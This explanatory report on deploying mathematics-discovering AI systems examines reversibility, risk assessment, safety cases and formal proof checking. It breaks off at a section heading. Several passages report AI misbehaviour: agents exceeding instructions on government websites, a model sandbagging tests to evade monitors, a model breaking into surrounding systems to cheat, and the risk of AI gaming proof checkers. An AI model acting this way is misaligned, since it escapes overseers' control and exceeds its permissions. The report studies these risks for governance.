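# How an institution decides whether to deploy an AI system that discovers mathematics, and who should authorise it

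## What has to be decided, and when

A mathematics-discovering system is an AI model that produces new mathematical results, including proofs that its makers may not understand. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported advances of this kind, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Each company has to decide what to do with its system without knowing what the system will find.

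A company trains such a model by having computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers improve. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Internal use means running it inside the company that built it, whether or not the company later releases it to outsiders. Deployment means putting a model to any use, which includes both internal use and release, but an argument for allowing internal use may not support release.

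### Proof and understanding

A proof is a chain of statements in which each one follows, by the rules of logic, from axioms, definitions or statements already proved. For example, a proof can show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Every odd number has the form 2a + 1, so the sum of two is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is a multiple of two. This covers every pair of odd numbers, which checking examples could never do. It also shows why the claim holds, because each odd number has one unit left over when split into pairs, and the two leftovers make another pair.

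People can check a long proof, and so know that its result is true, before anyone understands it. Checking only requires confirming that each step follows from what came before. A person can do this line by line, and a computer can do it if the proof is formal, meaning written in a language such as Lean that leaves no step to the reader's judgment. Understanding is harder to define, but roughly, people understand a proof when they can say in outline why the result holds, which steps are crucial, and where else the same idea might work.

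On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean version of the proof, around a million lines of code, expressed the intended statement, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official description of the prize problem expressly excludes the weak kind of existence that the model had established. So even when a checked proof settles a precisely worded statement, experts may still disagree about whether it was the statement they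 cared about.

Many mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote in September that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for insight, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. One of them, Terence Tao, compared getting an answer without understanding it to watching only the first and last ten minutes of a film, in CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's October manuscripts as raw research data that experts still had to turn into scientific understanding.

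A company that does not understand why a theorem holds also has more trouble deciding what to do next, because it cannot easily tell what else follows from the theorem, and so whom it might help or harm.

### OpenAI's internal model, August to December 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. Four days later, its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. In response, they set the model, which was still in training, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what followed.

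The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters rely on them to design aircraft and predict the weather. The open question was whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can reach unlimited speed, so at a singularity the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. The model proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's energy stays finite, but a vortex spirals inward, stretches and speeds up until the equations break down.

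OpenAI ran the model as a large team of agents, copies of the model that worked on a task and could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It asked some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, first settled an easier, related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). This surprised the researchers, who took it as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result to build on.

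The group that succeeded had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. It reached its proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem and generated about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

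The company announced the result on 8 September, eleven days after training began. On 21 September, it reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised its mathematicians. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, as Business Standard reported, but did not release the model.

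As of early December, there is no public sign that anyone outside OpenAI has access to the model. OpenAI said in October that it was working to release it responsibly but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company released a model called GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes Astra as a tool for complex professional and scientific work and does not connect it with the Navier–Stokes proof. It is not publicly known whether the two models share any training.

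### Five decisions, and what can be undone

Deploying a model involves several decisions. OpenAI faced at least five: whether to continue training, which problems to pose, whether to allow internal use, whether to publish results, and whether to release the model. A company can say yes to some and no to others, as OpenAI did. On 25 September it paused the training of its latest models. Four days later, according to its own list of releases, it released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and the week after that it published the 722 manuscripts. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, so both the release and the publication seem to have happened during the pause.

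The decisions also differ in how reversible they are. "Reversible" can mean either that the company can stop or that the effects end when it does.

Training is the easiest to stop. The company can save the weights, halt the computers and resume from the same point weeks later. The September pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), this was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The company cannot recover the time and money lost during a pause, and both losses matter when it has rivals. A pause also leaves the model's existing abilities intact, and the company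 can keep using the latest saved version as much as it likes.

An institution can change its choice of problems until the system finds an answer. OpenAI switched thousands of agents from one Millennium problem to another in the middle of a run. Once people have seen an answer, they cannot unlearn it, so a company that would rather not hold a particular piece of knowledge has to say so before it poses the question. The choice also affects outsiders. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, had spent months on related equations, and a rumour arising from their work prompted OpenAI's effort. They released their own result hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after word of the research spread; OpenAI denied any access to the pair's work and recognised their priority on the version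 of the Euler problem they had solved. Whoever is right, a research team loses the chance to solve an open problem first once someone else has solved it. OpenAI's account of the run mentions monitoring and isolation of the agents, but not anyone whose approval the researchers needed before choosing their targets.

Internal use is easy to overlook because it can begin before anyone has decided on it. The Navier–Stokes run was nominally an evaluation of an unfinished model, but it was in effect a large research project. When a further-trained version became available partway through, OpenAI moved the agents onto it. Training, posing problems and internal use all happened at once, which left no time to study the new version before giving it more work.

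A company can revoke internal access quickly. After a cyberattack involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then judged case by case which work could resume. The press described this as a halt to development, but OpenAI described a narrower restriction on running models, so even reports of a company stopping can confuse the decision to develop a model with the decision to run it. Revoking access does not undo what agents have already done to other people's computers or erase what staff have learned from the model's output.

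Publication is the decision that nobody can reverse. An author can correct or withdraw a paper, but readers keep their copies and can still use the theorem if it is sound. Under OpenAI's arrangements for its October manuscripts, corrections appear as new versions and the old ones stay public. This does no harm with most theorems, but it matters a great deal for a result that weakens a widely used method of encryption.

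It is hard to publish part of a result and hold back the rest. The physicists who examined the Yang–Mills proof released the Lean code in November but withheld the long explanatory document. Within hours, according to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, other groups had set AI agents to work on the code and begun publishing similar documents. The physicists gave up the restriction about a month after OpenAI's announcement, citing the controversy it had caused. A follow-up post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, objects that the delay had left outsiders with no way to challenge OpenAI's claims. A company that announces a result but withholds the argument creates this problem, and can avoid it only by publishing both or neither.

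A company that withholds a result can still change its mind later, but only until others hear of it or find it themselves. Any owner of a comparable system who learns that a problem has been solved knows where to look. The rumour that reached OpenAI on 1 September contained no mathematics and was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a form of the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. It still prompted a multimillion-dollar effort that succeeded within days.

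A company can release a model as a hosted service or let outsiders download the weights. In a hosted service, the weights stay on the company's computers and customers send in requests, so the company can end the service. OpenAI plans to do this with several older models, including GPT-5 and o3, on 11 December 2026. Programs that call them after that date will receive an error message, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also available only as a hosted service. If outsiders download the weights, copies run on machines the company does not control, and it cannot shut them down. Theft of the weights has the same result, even if the company never decided to release them.

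Releasing a mathematics-discovering system, even as a hosted service, also settles two of the other decisions for everyone who uses it, because customers then choose which problems to pose and what to publish. The company can later end the service, but it cannot take back what customers have already discovered. While the company holds the model back, however, no outsider can repeat the model's runs or put their own questions to it.

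OpenAI has usually published a model's mathematical results before releasing the model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that OpenAI found a disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős while evaluating an unreleased model, and published it in May 2026. Publication cannot be undone, whereas a company can partly undo the release of a model it hosts, so this order is less cautious for mathematics than it would be for most products. It is still defensible, because a company can examine 722 manuscripts before publishing them but cannot examine everything that customers will ask. That defence depends on somebody checking the manuscripts for possible harm as well as for errors.

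### The parts of a decision procedure

Any procedure for making these decisions needs evidence about what the system can do and has done, and a rule for choosing based on that evidence. It needs a person or group to apply the rule, and a check on them by someone who does not share their interests. It also needs a way to stop what has been approved after it has started.

OpenAI's September pause had some of these. The evidence was the agents' conduct on government websites, the way to stop worked, and the decider was OpenAI. Its stated rule was to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and by mid-November it had resumed after cutting the models off from the internet. As for a check, AGMAI, the independent group of mathematicians that had begun advising the company that same week, says it has no decision-making power at any AI company. Rai (2026), in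 *OpenAI's model solves 100+ maths problems, company forms advisory group*, adds that the group does not advise on how fast OpenAI should advance its internal mathematical research. The condition for resuming did not specify who inside the company had to be confident, or what would have counted as a reason not to be.

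## Assessing risk when the discoveries cannot be foreseen

Risk assessments usually start from a list of things that could go wrong. Nobody can complete that list for a system that discovers mathematics, because the most important consequences may follow from theorems that do not exist yet. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to its internal model to produce the October manuscripts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company could not have known in advance which problems the model would solve, let alone what each proof would make possible. Past experience also helps less than usual. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, and that past incidents cannot show what has yet to happen.

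An assessor can still examine what the system can do, which areas of mathematics it will work on, and who will have access to it and its results.

### The harms and how they would come about

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from a large enough product, and the widely used RSA system relies on that difficulty. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different one-way calculation, protects cryptocurrency, air-traffic control messages and software updates, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă*. Nobody has proved that the reverse calculations are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many able people have failed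 to find a fast method. Anyone who had one could read messages and forge signatures. Unlike a flaw in a single program, such a method would work against everyone who relies on the same mathematics.

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, infers the danger from what the systems have already done. Digi24 quotes his estimate that breaking public-key ciphers, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, is no harder than settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that an Anthropic system had just proved. The comparison is good evidence of what the systems can do but weaker evidence that the ciphers can be broken, because a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer may not exist, in which case no system could find one.

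A mathematical discovery could also speed up AI research. Training a model consists largely of repeating a few numerical operations an enormous number of times, so a faster algorithm for one of them would let a company train a stronger model on the same computers. That model might find the next improvement sooner. The danger is that capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. An assessor who examined theorems one at a time could easily miss this risk, because each gain may be small and look like harmless applied mathematics.

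Mathematical skill may carry over to breaking into computers. Finding a counterexample to a conjecture and finding an input that makes a program misbehave both take long, exact reasoning in search of a case that somebody overlooked. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published solutions by its model Astra to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Days later it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the same model, as Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra* reported. Better training in coding and general reasoning could have produced both abilities, so the timing does not prove that one caused the other. Either way, a jump in mathematical ability gives an assessor reason to test for hacking at once.

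False results do damage more slowly. Mathematicians build on published theorems without rechecking every one, so an error can spread to whatever depends on it. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, warned that wrong AI drafts take little effort to produce and could clutter the literature. Finding the mistake in one takes an expert's time. OpenAI acknowledged that October proofs without a formal check might contain errors, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reported that researchers had found nonsensical explanations among the manuscripts. Most such errors would only waste mathematicians' time, but a false proof that an encryption scheme is secure could do much more damage because engineers might rely on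 it.

Young mathematicians learn to do research by working on open problems that are challenging enough to learn from but can be solved in a few years. A system that solves those problems in bulk takes away the problems they would have trained on. According to Tom's Hardware, Tristan Buckmaster has said that the October release wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. The loss also affects safety, because institutions will need people with this training to judge what later systems produce.

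### The benefits

A fair assessment has to explain how each benefit would come about, just as it does for harms. In October OpenAI released its model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time any algorithm must take on certain hard problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* notes that researchers in fields from computational biology to database management had drawn conclusions from the hypothesis, and that its failure reopens the question of how fast some of their computations could run. The benefit is real but uncertain, because a method can be faster in theory, for large enough inputs, and still be slower on every input that anyone needs to process.

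The benefit to defenders is more immediate. In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that testing models on cryptography gives defenders time to act when a weakness is found early. This is true only if defenders learn of the weakness before attackers do and have a replacement for the vulnerable cryptography. If both conditions hold, a discovery that would have been disastrous in attackers' hands counts in favour of having run the AI system.

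An assessor should ask who would benefit, how soon, and whether the benefit would have come anyway. A six-month delay does little harm if a theorem has no urgent use, and it may give defenders the time they need if the discovery is a weakness in encryption.

The question of what would have happened anyway also applies to harms, where it is easier to abuse. Many AI developers assess marginal risk, the risk their system adds to some baseline, which is sometimes a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise steadily without showing up in any single assessment. For example, two companies could each use the other's system as the baseline and both report almost no added risk.

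### How an assessment is made

The assessor first has to fix which decision the assessment is meant to support, since internal use and release call for different evidence.

The most detailed recent example of capability testing concerns hacking rather than mathematics. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI first tested its model Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it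 produced working attacks on both.

Tests like these measure ability, but Ziosi and colleagues stress that risk also depends on who uses the system and in what setting. The tests may also underestimate ability, because testers sometimes give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have. Testing one agent for an hour would probably have given no hint that thousands working together could settle the Navier–Stokes problem. A model may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this on tests without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors.

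Testing a system that discovers mathematics is also difficult because a good test may itself produce a dangerous discovery. Evaluators can pose unsolved problems to ensure that the answers weren't in the training data, but then any correct solution is a new result. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. Evaluators could reduce this danger by testing the system on deliberately weakened ciphers, or on attacks published after its training ended, but these tests would measure less directly what it could do to a full-strength cipher.

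The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which it must add safeguards or stop. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August, said only that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI strengthened safeguards on that basis and confirmed the finding on 1 September. This is a sensible way to use a threshold under uncertainty, because a developer that waited for proof would be running the model without the added protection in the meantime.

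However, a system that discovers a fast factoring method and attacks nobody would meet neither condition. A threshold catches only the kind of danger its drafters had in mind. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, the published rules that link thresholds to safeguards, against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that thresholds often lacked a safety margin for errors in the assessment.

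A company can also sort problems by sensitivity before it gives them to the AI. It might hold back any problem whose solution would directly weaken a system in use, refer closely related problems to a specialist, and allow the rest. OpenAI seems to have adopted a crude version of this. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff not to put cryptography questions to the company's models and moved internal research on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*.

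Problems are hard to sort by risk because mathematics does not divide neatly into safe and dangerous subjects. Lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, belong to pure geometry but are also the basis of new encryption standards. Number theorists studied elliptic curves long before anyone used them to protect data. A rule that excludes only problems with "cryptography" in the title will miss some dangerous ones, while a rule that excludes every related problem will shut off large parts of number theory. Even a rule that excludes the right problems has a drawback. The Free Press Journal notes that someone else may find a weakness first, perhaps with a model that they have downloaded and run on their own computers, and a company that never looked will be unable to warn anyone.

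Outside testers can look for risks the developer has overlooked or would prefer not to find. Ziosi and colleagues identify two unsolved problems with outside testing. First, testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, but deeper access may expose the developer's secrets or help someone steal the model. Second, studies of early audits found that the developer often chose and paid the tester, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Testers of a system that discovers mathematics may also learn the dangerous result, so each tester added for independence is another person who has to keep it secret.

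Finally, the developer can combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues describe the usual components as inability (the model lacks the dangerous capability), control (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability) and alignment (the model is unlikely to attempt harm). The developer of a system that discovers mathematics can hardly argue inability in general, because it built the system to find what people could not. It may be able to argue inability in one area if it tests the system thoroughly there.

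In its published reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI conceded that the model had the dangerous ability and relied on control and alignment. It reported that when testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

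These arguments address malicious users and models that exceed their instructions, but a dangerous theorem can also result when a well-meaning researcher asks a question that looks harmless and a model that follows its instructions answers it correctly. A safety case for a system that discovers mathematics therefore has to cover what happens to the answers, including who sees them first and who checks them for possible harm before they circulate.

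Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems whose ways of failing are well known, and the method becomes less useful as risks grow more numerous, vaguer or harder to model. A safety case cannot rule out a risk that nobody has identified, so it may give decision-makers a false sense of safety. Developers also lack guidance on how to draw conclusions about harm from test results. They have no agreed way to combine unlike risks, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk is enough to reject an otherwise acceptable system. Outsiders know very little about how companies justify internal use, although companies usually run their most capable systems internally first.

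### Allowing for a flawed argument

Suppose that a safety case concludes that the chance of serious harm is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of harm if the argument is sound. The decision-maker needs the overall chance, which includes the possibility that the argument is wrong:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

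The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk of harm is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. The true risk is eleven times the stated one, and about ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a flaw.

A flaw rate of 1 in 100 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used an inadequate theory to calculate the age of the Earth, because he did not know about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954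 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

An AI safety case can fail in each of these ways. It may rest on a wrong assumption about what a system needs in order to do harm, or on tests that do not resemble real use. The people who prepare it may also make a mistake, as OpenAI did when it misconfigured some of Astra's medical tests and had to correct the published scores 19 days later.

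The formula shows that reducing the chance of a flaw in the argument can help more than lowering the risk the argument states. If the developer improves its argument until the stated risk is one in a billion, but the chance of a flaw stays the same, the total falls only from 11 in a million to 10. If it instead reduces the chance of a flaw from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total falls to about two in a million. Ord and colleagues recommend asking other people to repeat the calculations, and setting a "red" team that tries to demonstrate danger against a "blue" team that tries to assess it objectively. They also recommend a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. Two tests designed by the same team, with the same tools and the same idea of how harm would occur,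 are not independent.

The method's obvious weakness is that nobody knows how large the risk is if the assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept this, but argue that even a crude guess is better than treating that risk as zero, as a decision-maker does by taking the stated figure at face value. The correction matters only when the stated risk is very low. If an assessor already puts the risk at 10%, the possibility of a flaw could move it in either direction.

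### Lessons from particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether new particle colliders might destroy the Earth. In 1999 *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might create a black hole, tip empty space into a lower-energy state, or produce a "strangelet". A strangelet is a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. The review concluded that all three possibilities were "firmly excluded" and that there was no reason to delay the collider.

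Much of the reassurance came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. But debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon flies off at high speed, whereas particles that collide head-on can leave slow debris, which has more time to react with its surroundings. The physicists Dar, De Rujula and Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space, whose debris would slow down and end up inside new stars. If that debris were dangerous, stars would explode more often than they do, so they put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, concluded that the experiments were safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

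The argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk. Others did find flaws. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described ways the bounds from cosmic rays could fail, though he did not refute the theoretical arguments against strangelets. He also noted that the 1999 reviewers, in a later version of their review, said they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap that the experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still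 reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did better with the Large Hadron Collider. Its 2003 review relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, which nobody had observed. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added two arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one fails. They argued that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, and that cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. If the black holes were neutral as well as stable, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see.

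The review process was less impressive. Mangano also belonged to the CERN group that relied on the paper and wrote *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson describes how the claims grew stronger as they moved up the organisation. The paper's astronomical argument rested on eight white dwarfs. The group's report drew a broader conclusion, and the committee above it called the work "proof". A board that reads only the final summary of an AI safety case could be misled in the same way.

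Ord and colleagues thought the published safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider was not enough. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument that supported such a figure.

The collider case differs in several ways from that of a system that discovers mathematics. Cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions countless times without disaster. The nearest equivalent in cryptography is decades of failed attacks by human experts, but that record is much weaker evidence once a system can find proofs that those experts could not. The physicists also had a short list of disasters to exclude and could describe how each would have to happen.

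The probabilities also differ. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price observes that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and that assessors must often base such estimates on expert judgement because nothing better exists. The correction for flawed arguments adds little when a harm has probably already begun, as with false results in the literature. It is most useful when a developer claims that a catastrophe is almost impossible.

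Finally, CERN could have removed the risk by leaving its machine off, but a company that chooses not to look for a weakness in encryption leaves it for someone else to find. Its assessors therefore also have to estimate the risk of holding back, and the argument for holding back may be flawed too.

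## Checking proofs that no person understands

An institution has to know whether a theorem is true before it can work out whom the theorem might harm. No referee can check a proof by reading it when an AI system has written a thousand pages of argument or several million lines of code, so AI companies increasingly have computers check it instead.

### How a computer checks a proof

The first step is to formalise the statement, which means translating it into a formal language such as Lean. For example, "the sum of two odd numbers is even" becomes "for all natural numbers m and n, if m = 2a + 1 for some a, and n = 2b + 1 for some b, then m + n = 2c for some c".

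In the proof assistant Lean, a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even is a kind of program. It takes a and b and returns a number c for which the sum of 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 is 2c. Here c is a + b + 1, and the program also returns a derivation of (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) from the rules of arithmetic. Every object in Lean has a type, as the number 7 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. To check a proof, a small part of Lean called the kernel computes the proof's type and checks that it matches the statement.

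The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so people who rely on a result have to trust the kernel but not the AI that wrote the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he released about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had run the code through several checkers and found every step valid.

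New proofs can draw on a shared library called Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in it. People used to translate proofs into formal code by hand, which was very slow. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written code is often padded. One AI-written proof about spheres in 24 dimensions shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, considers formal checking practical for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model.

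### What can still go wrong

A bug in the kernel can let a false statement through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in arithmetic. It was invalid, and the kernel accepted it only because of such a bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' account. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of the report.

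An independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. However, *The Lean Language Reference* (Lean FRO, 2026) warns that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug in nanoda. Two checkers are unlikely to fail together by accident, but this becomes more likely if an AI system is searching for anything that both will accept, as it might if its developer rewards it for passing the check. The developers have repaired both bugs, and a kernel error is now a smaller worry than an error in the statement.

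Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line example of a theorem formalised wrongly. Fermat's Last Theorem rules out any solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. If someone formalises it as a claim about all natural numbers, the formal statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless because no proof of the statement would pass. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove does more damage. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, every claim about "all" such objects is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

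A Lean expert can usually spot such mistakes, but some statements are very long. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines because Mathlib already contains the necessary definitions. A recent attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Human experts have checked Mathlib's definitions carefully, but AI systems are now writing whole libraries. A wrong definition in a shared library affects every theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but expect "lasting damage" if people do it badly.

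A formal proof can also be incomplete. If an argument relies on a published theorem that nobody has formalised, its author can add that theorem as an axiom or mark the gap with the word "sorry". Lean then checks the rest on the assumption that the missing part is true. A reviewer can have Lean list these assumptions, but somebody must then judge them by ordinary mathematical review.

Finally, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean code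 had passed might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so establishes less. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its argument. They say the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not allege that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs.

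The same paper argues that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical language is ambiguous. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, but this takes much longer than running the checker, and companies have less incentive to pay for it, since the theorem is true either way.

### The October release

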